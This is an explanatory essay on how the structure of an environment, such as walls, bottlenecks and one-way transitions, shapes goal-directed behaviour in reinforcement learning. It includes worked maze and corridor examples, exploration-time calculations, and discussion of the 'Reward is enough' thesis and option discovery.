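# How the structure of an environment produces goal-directed behaviour in reinforcement learning

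## Reward, environment and goal-directed behaviour: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. Agents often learn behaviour that looks purposeful. They head for something and get around obstacles, sometimes even when the reward was rare, was given for something else, or was absent. This behaviour may come partly from the reward, where there is one, and partly from the learning method, but the structure of the environment, including its walls, opponents and dead ends, also affects what the agent learns to do. The question is how much of the purposeful behaviour comes from that structure, and how we could tell.

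### A maze of ten cells

Researchers usually write such a task down as a *Markov decision process*. Two short corridors are enough to show its parts:

```
+----+----+----+----+----+
| A1   A2   A3   A4   A5 |
+----+----+    +----+    +
| B1   B2   B3   B4   B5 |
+----+----+----+----+----+
```

The agent starts in A1 and the goal is B1. A wall separates the corridors except at two doors, between A3 and B3 and between A5 and B5. The ten cells are the *states*. The *actions* are a step north, south, east or west. The *transitions* determine which state follows each action. A step east from A1 leads to A2, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it is. In general the transitions are probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), and the process is *Markov* because they depend only on the present state and action. The *reward* is 1 for the step that enters B1 and 0 for every other step. Entering B1 also ends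 the *episode*, and the agent starts again from A1.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The random policy, for instance, gives every available action the same probability. To compare policies one needs a score, and the usual score discounts the future: each further step of waiting multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. The *value function* is the expected discounted sum of future reward from a state s,

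V^π(s) = E_π[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s₀ = s ],

and Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The shortest way from A1 to B1 takes five steps (east, east, south, west, west), so with γ = 0.9 the best attainable value of A1 is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If somebody shuts the door at A3, the shortest way takes nine steps and the value falls to 0.9⁸, about 0.43. The reward is exactly what it was.

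A1 and B1 share a wall. Physically they are as close as two cells can be, yet they lie five steps apart, or nine. What counts for the learner is distance in the *transition graph*, the network whose points are the states and whose arrows are the moves that actions make possible. The *geometry of the environment* is the shape of this graph, with its distances, loops and dead ends. It includes *bottlenecks*, small sets of transitions that every path from start to goal must use; the far door becomes one when the near door shuts. Arrows may also run one way only, as with a ledge that the agent can drop from but cannot climb, and then the way there and the way back differ in length, which no floor plan in metres would show. (The successor matrix, the expected discounted number of visits from each state to each other state, summarises the graph as a given policy travels it.)

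The boundary of the environment is partly a matter of convention. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) count everything outside the decision-making entity as environment, including the agent's own body, any other agents, the rule that terminates and resets an episode, and the reward signal. Asking whether the reward or the environment explains a behaviour requires separating the two, which leaves the environment as states, actions, transitions, starting states and episode endings.

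### Four ways to pay an agent

The reward in the maze is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero on nearly all transitions. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi in 2017 and 2018, also learned from a sparse reward. Its reward was 0 until the last move of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

An *indirect* reward is given for one thing but leads the agent to learn another that helps achieve it. Silver and colleagues describe a squirrel whose reward is satiation. The squirrel gets no reward for remembering where it buried its nuts, but it goes hungry if it forgets.

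A *shaped* reward is a task reward with extra terms to guide the learning. Suppose the designer of the maze adds a small payment for getting closer to B1 in a straight line and a matching charge for getting further away. In an open field this would help. In the maze it charges the agent for the first two steps of the shortest route, since A2 and A3 both lie further from B1 than A1 does. To give useful advice the designer would have to measure distance along the graph, and so write knowledge of the walls into the reward. (One family of extra terms, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy as it was, though bad advice of this form can still slow the learning.)

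An *intrinsic* reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience. For example, the reward might be proportional to the agent's error in predicting its next observation. An agent with this reward would seek out cells it could not yet predict, and once it had learned to predict them all, the reward would not favour B1 over any other cell.

The labels overlap. AlphaZero's reward is sparse, and it is also indirect, because no term of it mentions openings or territory.

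### When behaviour counts as goal-directed

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat a goal as a representation that controls rational behaviour and combines with other representations, including new knowledge about the world. They call this flexible combination perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Finding a representation inside a trained network is hard, so testing behaviour alone is more practical. An experimenter can start the agent in varied states and check whether it still reaches the target, then block its usual route and check whether it takes another.

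A different agent has merely stored the sequence east, east, south, west, west. It reaches B1 every time it starts from A1, so an observer who only watched it start there could not tell it from an agent that was pursuing the goal. When it starts from A2, it walks to A4, bumps into the wall and walks back to A2. When it starts from A1 with the near door shut, it bumps into the door at A3 and walks back to A1. It reached the target only because the stored sequence happened to fit one layout and one starting position.

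Shutting a door is a harder test than changing the starting cell. An agent that follows a table of the best action for each cell can handle any starting cell, provided that training covered them all. If the near door is then shut, the table still lists "south" for A3, so the agent keeps pushing at the door until further learning corrects the entry. An agent that plans on a map of the maze can turn round at once if it notices the change. A report that an agent "found another route" therefore means little unless it also states how much retraining the agent had between the door being shut and the new route being found.

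Psychologists use a related test called devaluation. Abel and Ho give the example of moving the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, experimenters take that as evidence of a goal, and if it keeps going, as evidence of a habit. Devaluation changes what is worth reaching, while a blocked route changes how to reach it, so an agent could pass either test and fail the other.

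### Simon's castle and Simon's ant

The idea that an organism's environment might explain much of its apparent cleverness is older than most of reinforcement learning. Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and one of the founders of AI, published "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" in 1956. Economists of the time modelled people as picking the best of all their options, which takes more information and computation than any organism has. Simon asked how simple a mechanism of choice could be and still reproduce the broad features of adaptive behaviour. The organisms he described *satisfice*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains as going through the options and taking the first that reaches a preset level of acceptability.

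Simon later retold the model as a short story, which he included in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. A man named Hugo lives in a castle with countless rooms. Each room has four or five glass doors, which he cannot open again from the other side, and a few rooms have a table with food on it. When Hugo is hungry, he looks through each door in turn. If he sees a table, he walks to it; if not, he goes through one of the doors and looks again. He has never been in real danger of starving.

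Hugo's success in finding food depends largely on the castle. Suppose each room has d exits, Hugo can see v rooms ahead along every branch, and a fraction p of the rooms, scattered at random, hold food. Then about d^v rooms lie at the edge of his sight, and the chance that at least one of them holds food is 1 − (1 − p)^(d^v). With four exits and a view of five rooms, that makes 1,024 rooms. If one room in a thousand holds food, a single look at that edge succeeds about 64 per cent of the time. If food is a hundred times rarer, the same rule succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. Hugo's success also depends on his tastes. In the story, he acquires a taste for French bread and ripe olives, and has to spend more of each day looking for dinner even though the castle hasn't changed.

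The better-known version is in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996), where an ant crosses a beach on its way home, angling up a small dune and going round a pebble. Its path, drawn on paper, is irregular and hard to describe. Simon argues that this complexity is in the surface of the beach. Another small creature with a home in the same place might well follow a very similar path, and so might a robot of the ant's size with a few rules, such as to climb steep slopes obliquely and go round anything it cannot climb.

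In Simon's example, the ant's path depends on the ant as well as the beach, though people sometimes quote it as if the beach explained everything. The ant has a general sense of where home lies, rules for dealing with obstacles, and the goal of getting home. Without that goal, the ant would make no real path across the same beach. Simon claimed only that the complexity of the ant's behaviour is "largely a reflection" of the complexity of its environment. He offered this as an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by assuming that the ant has quite simple properties and seeing whether they account for its behaviour on this beach and similar ones.

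Simon then put "human beings" in place of the ant, and his own evidence both supports and weakens the new claim. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver knows that D = 5. That leaves 9!, or 362,880, ways to assign the other digits. A solver who assigns them one at a time and drops a line at the first contradiction faces a search tree of 68 branches. One who always turns to the most constrained column next has only six possibilities left at the end. Simon concluded that once a solver has settled on a strategy, the course of the search depends only on the structure of the problem. Even if that is right, the choice of strategy matters too, because the first change of strategy alone cut the search by a factor of more than five thousand while the puzzle and the goal stayed the same.

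Applying Simon's example of the ant directly to reinforcement learning raises two further problems. First, the ant arrives on the beach with its rules and sense of direction and learns nothing there, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to acquire the equivalent from its rewards. Where this competence comes from is a large part of what needs explaining. Second, to defend his hypothesis for people, Simon proposed counting a person's stored memories as part of the environment rather than the organism. For a learning agent, this would settle the question by definition, since everything the agent had learned would count as environment.

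Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, reads Simon as needing both the environment, which constrains behaviour, and the inner architecture, which limits how the creature can adapt to that environment. On this reading, the architecture is what stays the same from one environment to the next, so watching Simon's ant on several beaches might show what the ant itself contributes, which watching it on a single beach cannot do.

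### Three explanations and an intervention

Suppose an agent has learned the five-step route to B1. The reward, the environment and the learning algorithm all help explain this. The reward is given only at B1, the environment's walls allow no shorter route, and the algorithm tried enough moves to reach B1 by chance and then determined which of them had mattered. Arguing over which factor "really" produced the route is unproductive. It is more useful to hold two of them fixed, vary the third, and retrain the agent to see what changes.

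If the near door is shut, a competent agent learns the nine-step route through the far one. If the reward is for entering A5 instead of B1, it learns to walk east. If the reward stays at B1 but the learner always repeats its first action, it never gets there, whatever that action is. So the reward explains where the route ends, the walls explain its shape, and the choice of learner determines whether there is a route at all. Because these factors explain different things, the behaviour can't be divided into shares due to each. They also interact, since shutting the near door makes no difference to an agent whose reward is at A5.

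Clean interventions are hard to design. In the maze, reaching B1 both gives the reward and ends the episode. If an experimenter moves the reward to A5 but leaves the ending at B1, only the reward has changed, but the agent can now collect it repeatedly by stepping in and out of A5. If the experimenter also moves the ending, both the reward and the environment have changed. Even a behaviour that persists through every variation tested may change under an untested one.

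Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, raise the deeper objection that facts and values may not be separable in the way the test requires. Standard reinforcement learning treats the description of the world and the reward as separate components. Amir and colleagues suggest that in people and animals the goal shapes the description. For example, someone crossing a busy road attends to the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road attends to which cars are free. This is a serious problem in studies of rats, because the experimenter can only guess at the animal's states and rewards. It is less serious for programs because, as Amir and colleagues note, a designer typically specifies both components in advance, and can edit one without changing the other. The trained agent's internal representation of its world may still mix the two.

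### The thesis that reward is enough

Silver and colleagues' thesis appears to emphasise the role of reward. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities (perception, memory, planning, language, social skill) can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment, without a separate objective for each ability. They set aside a trivial version of this, in which a designer induces any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. They claim that the abilities arise implicitly when an agent pursues simple rewards that are not defined in terms of those abilities.

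"Reward is enough" relies on the environment at every step of its argument. It reasons that the natural world is so complex that an animal needs sophisticated abilities to succeed in it. Since reward measures success, whatever behaviour maximises reward in such a world must exhibit those abilities. In the paper's example, a squirrel needs its skill with nuts because of wind, snow, branches, the varied shapes of nuts and the mechanics of its own body. The paper suggests that a squirrel maximising survival time or reproductive success instead of satiation would still need to perceive, move and manipulate, so the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". Read as a prediction about interventions, this means that one can vary the reward a good deal and keep the abilities, as long as the world stays rich. The paper's comparison of board games also suggests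 that the environment shapes what an agent learns. The same method, rewarded for winning each time, learned about influence and territory in Go, and about piece mobility in chess and shogi. The comparison does not fully isolate the environment, since changing the game also changes what counts as a win, but the rules of play plainly had much to do with the difference.

"Enough", then, means enough as an objective, given a rich environment and a capable learner. Silver and colleagues describe a good agent as one that does well at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They also allow that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

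Critics have mostly focused on the reward itself. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue that rewards need several components, not a single number. Abel and Ho report a theorem that, in any finite environment, some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state. This counts against the older *reward hypothesis*, that rewards can represent all goals. Silver and colleagues distinguish their own thesis from this hypothesis, because theirs requires only that pursuing some single reward produces many abilities.

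For this report, the argument has a greater weakness, which is that it concerns behaviour that maximises reward. An agent in training does not start with such behaviour and has to find the reward first. Silver and colleagues remark that learning over very long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. Even in the ten-cell maze, an agent that has never entered B1 has received only zero rewards, and no algorithm can tell from those that B1 is worth reaching.

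## Finding a sparse reward by chance: how the layout sets the odds

Many common algorithms move at random until they find their first reward. Q-learning, a standard example, shows why. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state and corrects the estimate after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. If all the estimates start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. Q-learning agents usually choose actions by the *ε-greedy* rule: with probability ε they act at random, and otherwise they take the action with the highest estimate. When all the estimates are equal and the agent breaks ties at random, both branches of the rule amount to the random policy. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker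 (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, make the point for *undirected* exploration in general, meaning exploration that adds noise to the agent's choices without tracking how uncertain it is about each action. Until the agent starts to see returns that differ, such exploration follows the uniform random policy.

Until the agent first reaches the reward, the reward only defines which state counts as a success and has no effect on what the agent does. The transition graph determines where random moves lead, and therefore how long the first success takes.

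### Two corridors

Two corridors each have eleven states in a row, numbered 0 to 10. In both, the agent starts in state 0, moves left or right with equal probability, and is rewarded only for entering state 10. In the first corridor, a left move takes the agent back one state, or leaves it in place if it is in state 0. In the second, a left move takes it back to state 0 from any state.

For the first corridor, let h(i) be the expected number of moves to get from state i to state i + 1. In state 0, half the moves leave the agent where it is, so h(0) = 1 + ½h(0), which gives h(0) = 2. From any later state, the agent makes one move, and half the time it moves back one state and has to return to state i before trying again. So h(i) = 1 + ½[h(i − 1) + h(i)], which simplifies to h(i) = h(i − 1) + 2. The ten stages take 2, 4, 6, …, 20 moves on average, or 10 × 11 = 110 in total.

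For the second corridor, let H(k) be the expected number of moves from state 0 to state k. To reach state k + 1, the agent must first reach state k and then make one more move, which sends it back to state 0 half the time. So H(k + 1) = H(k) + 1 + ½H(k + 1), which simplifies to H(k + 1) = 2H(k) + 2. The values are 2, 6, 14 and so on, up to H(10) = 2¹¹ − 2 = 2,046.

Expected moves before the first reward, under the random policy:

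| States in the row | Left steps back one | Left returns to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 62 |
| 11 | 110 | 2,046 |
| 21 | 420 | 2,097,150 |

The two eleven-state corridors have the same reward and the same shortest path. In both, the best policy is to go right everywhere, and its value at the start is γ⁹. They differ only in where the left moves lead. Because the reward and the learner are the same, this difference in the environment accounts for the whole gap between 110 and 2,046.

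The gap depends on the agent having time to recover from its mistakes. If every episode ends after ten moves, the agent succeeds in either corridor only by making ten right moves in a row, so the odds are 1 in 1,024 per episode in both.

The odds also depend on whether the learner moves at random. Moerland and colleagues trained neural-network agents on a chain in which one action in each state moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode. A random policy fails 2^(N−1) − 1 times on average before it first reaches the end of a chain of N states, which is 1,023 failures for eleven states. ε-greedy agents solved the task when the correct action was the same in every state, but learned nothing, even on the shortest chain, when it was drawn separately for each state. The two chains differ only in the names of the actions, so a uniform random walk would take equally long on both. Moerland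 and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's tendency to generalise. A network that comes to favour one action in a few states will tend to favour it in the others, and an agent that keeps repeating the correct action reaches the end.

A learner can do better without relying on luck if it records where each move led and always heads for the nearest untried move. In the return-to-start corridor, it makes at most one wrong move in each of the ten states and walks back after each, so it reaches the reward in no more than 65 moves. Setting the starting estimates far above any attainable return also helps, because each move that turns out worse than estimated lowers the estimate for that action, leaving untried actions with the highest estimates. The exponential figure therefore depends on both the layout and how the learner explores it.

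### The time it takes to see everything

In the corridors we know where the reward is, but Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, consider how long the search could take when the reward might be anywhere. They model the agent's behaviour before its first reward as a random walk on the transition graph. They argue that this is reasonable for an agent with no prior knowledge, and that it is also a worst case, since more sophisticated exploration should usually be faster.

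The *hitting time* from one state to another is the number of steps the walk needs to get there. The *cover time* is the number of steps it needs to visit every state, and its expected value is taken for the worst starting state. A walk that has visited every state must have visited the goal, wherever the goal is, so the expected cover time is an upper limit on the expected time to the first success. It also has an upper limit of its own, which depends only on the graph:

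E[cover time] ≤ (n² ln n / λ₂)(1 + o(1)).

Here n is the number of states, and the last factor approaches 1 as the graph grows. The *algebraic connectivity*, λ₂, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the *graph Laplacian* ℒ = I − T^(−1/2) A T^(−1/2), where A has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring states and T is the diagonal matrix of each state's number of neighbours. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0; λ₂ is also 0 if the graph is in separate pieces, is close to 0 if only a few links join two large parts, and grows as the parts become better connected.

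Jinnai and colleagues checked these relations on 100 random graphs, each with ten states and the same number of links. Better-connected graphs tended to have shorter cover times, and a random policy tended to reach a randomly placed goal in fewer steps when the cover time was short. Because all the graphs had the same number of states and links, the differences in cover time must have come from how the links were arranged.

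The bound ranks layouts much better than it predicts cover times. For a plain row of eleven states, λ₂ is about 0.049 and the main term of the bound is about 5,900 moves, but the true expected cover time from the middle, the worst starting state, is 125 moves.

A more serious limitation is that the theory assumes every link runs both ways. It counts two states as neighbours if a move leads from either one to the other. In the second corridor, nearly every state has a left move to the start, so the theory treats the start as directly linked to nearly every state. This makes the harder corridor look better connected than the easier one. To explain the figure of 2,046, a theory has to account for the direction of each move.

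### When random exploration is enough

*When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) measures exploration by the *covering length*, the number of steps within which a random walk from any starting state has at least an even chance of trying every action in every state. Visiting every state is not enough, because Q-learning has to learn about actions. Even-Dar and Mansour had earlier proved that the time Q-learning needs to become accurate is at most polynomial in the covering length. So if the covering length is itself polynomial in the size of the problem, an agent can explore at random for a fixed period, switch to the actions that look best, and act nearly optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps.

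With S states and A actions, Liu and Brunskill prove that the covering length is at most

8A ln(4SA) · [ 2 ln(2/φ_min) / ln(2/(2 − λ)) + 1 ] · Σ 1/φ(s).

Here φ is the *stationary distribution*, the share of time that a random walk spends in each state in the long run, and φ_min is the smallest of these shares. The sum runs over all states. λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a version of the Laplacian that allows for one-way arrows. Random exploration is efficient if neither 1/φ_min nor 1/λ grows faster than a polynomial.

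A small λ indicates a bottleneck. For any group of states where the walk spends at most half its time, some fraction of that time is followed by a step out of the group. The smallest such fraction for any group is the *Cheeger constant*, h. Since λ is at least h²/2, h must be small when λ is small. Two big rooms joined by a narrow door have a small h, because a walk in either room seldom goes through the door.

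The corridors show that φ and λ measure different difficulties. If the walk continues after reaching state 10, where a right move leaves it in place, it spends 1/11 of its time in each state of the first corridor. In the second, it spends half its time in state 0, a quarter in state 1, and 1/1,024 in state 10. Yet the second corridor has the larger Cheeger constant, 1/2 against 1/10, because half of all moves from any state lead straight back to the start. The second corridor has no bottleneck, but the walk rarely reaches state 10 because it keeps returning to the start.

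Random exploration can also be inefficient when a short route exists. Many algorithms that explore strategically have guarantees that depend on the *diameter*, the longest expected trip between two states when the agent uses the best policy for that trip. The second corridor has a diameter of ten, and Liu and Brunskill use chains like it to show that a small diameter does not make random exploration efficient.

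They also give a simple condition that bounds φ. An environment has *locally symmetric actions* if every action leading from s to s′ has a matching action leading from s′ back to s with the same probability. A random walk then behaves as it would on an undirected graph, and the share of time it spends in a state is proportional to the weight of that state's connections. Most grid worlds meet this condition.

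Liu and Brunskill use the same ideas to explain a contrast between two Atari games. Agents with ε-greedy exploration had learned Pong relatively easily by 2013 but had struggled with *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an explorer must get through several rooms full of traps. He returns to a starting point when he dies, which makes the game resemble the second corridor. For Pong, they argue that whatever angle the ball arrives at, the player can bring about any other, so no exchange is a trap. They reduce the whole state of the game to that angle, ignore the ball's speed and the edges of the screen, and assume a deterministic opponent. The analogy is informal, and they did not measure φ or λ in either game. The difficulty is specific to this way of exploring, because agents given bonuses for novelty were already doing much better at *Montezuma's Revenge* by 2016.

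### Skills derived from the transition graph

Longer steps can speed up a slow random walk. An agent can take them by using *options*, which are skills it can choose as if they were single actions. Each option consists of the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow and a rule for stopping. An option that leads from one state to another adds a link between them to the graph the agent explores, although the environment itself doesn't change.

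Jinnai and colleagues choose these links with an algorithm they call *covering options*:

1. Compute the eigenvector of the Laplacian that belongs to λ₂. It assigns a number to each state, with similar numbers for neighbours, and so spreads the graph out along a line.
2. Take the states with the highest and lowest numbers and create an option in each direction between them.
3. Add the new link to the graph and repeat.

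In a simple row of states, the first link the algorithm adds joins the two ends. The algorithm targets λ₂ because nobody knows an efficient way to find the links that minimise the cover time itself. Extra links can lengthen the cover time, which is known as Braess's paradox. The agent keeps all its ordinary moves, so it can still follow the best policy.

In a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, adding eight options raised λ₂ from 0.023 to 0.065 and cut the expected cover time from 1,094.8 to 672.0. In a larger maze, agents that built options while they learned reliably found the goal, while agents with only ordinary moves did not find it. The theory somewhat overstates the benefit of options because it counts each one as a single move, even though the agent still has to walk through every cell along the way.

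The larger qualification is that in some of these tests the experimenters gave the agent the complete graph, while in others the agent estimated it from its own wandering. An agent given the complete graph skips most of the exploring and knows everything about the maze except which state gives the reward. That can be a fair assumption when the agent has to solve many tasks in one world, which is how Jinnai and colleagues justify it. But the improvement then comes from giving the learner knowledge of the environment.

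An agent can gather some of that knowledge itself, without any reward. Machado and Bowling (2016), in *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards*, had an agent wander and record how its description of the world changed at each step. A standard matrix decomposition then grouped the changes that tended to occur together. For instance, if the agent leaves a building, the light, the temperature and the ground underfoot change at once, and the method groups these into one change, "outside the building". Each pattern became the reward for a new option, which the agent could use the next time it wandered. The agent could then bring about events that had been rare with a single decision, and could reach other events from there.

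One experiment tested option discovery on a ring of 4,096 states with no reward anywhere. In the first round, when the agent could take only single steps, it got 29.3 states from its start on average over 30 runs. After one round of discovered options it got 168.7 states away, and after five rounds 298.9. Each round lasted 1,000 steps. The options replaced back-and-forth movement with long runs in one direction, though the far side of the ring was still 2,048 states away and the results varied greatly between runs. The agent saw its position as a twelve-digit binary number, and each option was to flip a particular digit, so the designers' choice of code, as well as the ring's layout, helped determine which skills it found. The experimenters also computed the policy for each option with value iteration, a planning method that uses the transition probabilities.

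Later work has made such methods practical without an explicit graph. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of learning with options, reports that the eigenvectors of the successor matrix are equivalent to those of the Laplacian, so an agent can obtain them by learning the successor matrix step by step from its own experience. When observations are images, neural networks can estimate the eigenvectors. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes options that follow such estimates and can find routes between weakly connected regions, where an agent taking single random actions would rarely cross. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) cites a method that learns the estimates from pixels during play, gives extra weight to novel states, and uses the resulting options to explore Atari and other games with sparse rewards.

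*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) describes another approach, in which the agent starts each episode with a subgoal at the frontier between familiar and unfamiliar states. The method favours subgoals that seem easy to reach from the start and close to the main goal. Once the agent reaches the subgoal, or finds something new on the way, it may turn to the main goal. Over ten runs in small grid worlds, the method did about as well as novelty bonuses in hallways that require an exact sequence of moves, but worse than them at reaching the main goal in a four-room grid. The abstract's claim that it outperforms the dominant baselines on the main goal is therefore too strong. It was clearly the best method at reaching arbitrary other places in that grid, which suggests that it had learned more of the layout. The method counts visits to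 individual states, so for now it works only where states and actions are discrete.

### Bottlenecks without a reward

People often treat the sparsity of rewards as a measure of a task's difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) test this idea in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They define *reward density* as the share of all transitions that give more than the base reward, which is usually zero. By that definition, the two corridors are equally sparse, since each has one rewarded transition in twenty.

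Molinghen and Lenaerts constructed a case in which the density of rewards rises while the chance of reaching one falls. An agent moves about a grid of 25 tiles, one of which is the exit, and on each step it can go in one of four directions or stay. The grid has 101 transitions, three of which enter the exit and carry a reward, so the density is 3/101, or about 0.0297. The experimenters then disabled one, two, three and finally four useful moves that carried no reward. This raised the density to 3/97, about 0.0309, because the rewarded moves made up a larger share of those left. As more moves were disabled, an agent that explored at random for 200,000 steps, in episodes of at most 12, 13 or 14 steps, reached the exit less often.

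The grid was designed as a counterexample to the claim that density determines difficulty, and the density rose by only about 4 per cent. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, but it does not show how often density is a poor guide to difficulty in the tasks researchers use.

Their own account of difficulty starts from bottlenecks, counting only those with the fewest possible transitions. A bottleneck has *zero-incentive dynamics* if none of its transitions gives more than the base reward, so the agent gets no sign from the reward that getting through was progress.

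This definition is too broad to measure difficulty. In both corridors, each of the ten right moves needed to reach state 10 is itself a bottleneck, and nine of them carry no reward. Yet a random walk gets through the first corridor in 110 moves on average. An unrewarded bottleneck becomes a serious obstacle when the agent is unlikely to pass it by chance or likely to lose its progress afterwards.

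The laser task that Molinghen and Lenaerts study is hard in this way. Four agents must cross a grid with three coloured laser beams and reach the exits. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The reward is +1 for each gem collected and each agent that reaches an exit, and −1 for a death, which also ends the episode. There is no reward for blocking or crossing a beam.

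They trained five methods on this task for 4 million steps, with 16 runs each. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, are meant to discover subgoals and had beaten simpler methods on a benchmark based on the video game *StarCraft*. Here neither did better than VDN, a simpler method already known to fail on the task. When the experimenters added a reward for crossing the beams, all five methods learned to get every agent out. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that MASER and HAVEN can only exploit subgoals that already bring some reward. MASER, for example, picks its subgoals by their expected return, so it has no basis for choosing a crossing that has never led to a reward.

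The layout stayed the same in this comparison, but in the version with rewarded crossings, each agent also received a count of the steps since it had crossed each beam. Part of the improvement might come from that extra information.

A further experiment changed only when the reward for a crossing arrived. On a smaller map with two lasers, VDN agents received a shared reward 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps after each agent first crossed each beam. If an episode ended before a reward was due, the agents received it at the end, so the reward density was the same in every condition. Over 30 runs per condition, agents with shorter delays learned better policies in 300,000 steps. Agents with an immediate reward learned a good policy much faster than agents with no reward for crossing. Even a delay of a few steps made it harder to learn which action had earned the reward. How much harder probably depends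 on the learning algorithm, and the experiment used only VDN.

A bottleneck is a feature of the transition graph whether or not it carries a reward, so a method that examines the graph might find bottlenecks that MASER and HAVEN missed. Molinghen and Lenaerts tried one such method from 2005, which builds a graph from recent episodes and looks for the few links between densely connected regions. On a simple map with a single doorway, it worked very well for one agent. With two agents its results were much less certain, and with three it no longer found the doorway, even after a million random steps. The state of the environment includes every agent's position, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the same state rarely occurs twice. Molinghen and Lenaerts conclude that no existing method overcomes unrewarded bottlenecks. That goes further than their tests,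 since they did not try options based on neural-network estimates of the eigenvectors, which can generalise between similar states and so do not require repeated visits to each one.

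## How one rewarded state gives direction to every other

Once an agent has found the reward, it still has to learn which way to go from everywhere else. In the ten-cell maze, only the step into B1 brings a reward, yet a trained agent moves in the right direction from each of the other nine cells. This is because the value function spreads the single reward over all the states from which the agent can reach it. A little algebra separates the reward's contribution to that spread from the contribution of the transitions.

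### The value function as a product

Take any fixed policy, and leave out the states that end the episode, since no reward follows them. Let P(s, s′) be the probability that an agent following the policy moves from s to s′, and let r(s) be the reward it expects from its next move in s. The value of s is this expected reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. For all states at once,

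V = r + γPV.

Collecting the terms in V gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and so

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r = M r.

M is the successor matrix. Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language*, write it as a sum, which shows why its entries count visits:

M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

The matrix P^t holds the probability of being in each state after t moves, and the starting position counts as a visit.

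Now suppose that only one transition in the whole environment carries a reward, a reward of 1 for taking action a* in state s*. Then r is zero everywhere except at s*, where it equals the probability that the policy takes a*. The product shrinks to

V(s) = π(a* | s*) · M(s, s*).

The values of all the states are therefore one column of M multiplied by a constant. The reward determines which column. The transitions, the policy and the discount factor determine how the values rise towards s* and along which routes.

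### A corridor of five states

Five states lie in a row. The agent moves left or right with equal probability, and a left move in state 1 leaves it where it is. Entering state 5 brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, each of the two moves contributes half of 0.9 times the value of the next state, so the equations are

V₁ = 0.45V₁ + 0.45V₂
V₂ = 0.45V₁ + 0.45V₃
V₃ = 0.45V₂ + 0.45V₄
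V₄ = 0.45V₃ + 0.5.

The solution is about 0.275, 0.336, 0.472 and 0.712. The fourth column of M is exactly twice these numbers, because an agent in state 4 steps right only half the time.

These are the values under random movement, and they already show the way to the goal. Suppose the agent now takes whichever action has the higher Q instead of moving at random. In state 1, a left move is worth 0.9 × 0.275, or 0.247, and a right move is worth 0.9 × 0.336, or 0.302, so it goes right. It also goes right in the other three states, and always going right is the best policy. This result does not depend on the particular discount factor of 0.9. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves that in a similar five-state chain, where reaching the goal does not end the episode, values under random play never rise as the agent moves away from the goal.

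The corridor also makes it easy to change one factor at a time. The table gives the values under the random policy for five versions of the corridor.

| Version | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain corridor | 0.275 | 0.336 | 0.472 | 0.712 |
| One-way passage from state 1 to state 4 | 0.573 | 0.516 | 0.573 | 0.758 |
| Wall between states 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.909 |
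| Both the passage and the wall | 0.602 | 0.429 | 0.351 | 0.909 |
| Plain corridor, reward moved to the left end | 1.795 | 1.083 | 0.611 | 0.275 |

The passage replaces the useless left move in state 1. This raises the state's value from the lowest to a tie with state 3, and an agent in state 2 can now go either way, since both routes take three moves. The wall alone reduces the values of the first three states to zero. The reward is still in the same place, but an agent in those states has no differences in value to follow. With both the wall and the passage, the values to the left of the wall fall from left to right instead of rising. An agent in state 3 therefore does best to move away from the goal and take the longer route through the passage, even though state 4 is next to it on the floor plan.

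The last version keeps the transitions of the plain corridor, and state 5 still ends the episode, but the agent is now rewarded for bumping into the left-hand wall. Each state's value is now half the corresponding entry in the first column of the same matrix M. Some values exceed 1 because the agent can bump into the wall repeatedly.

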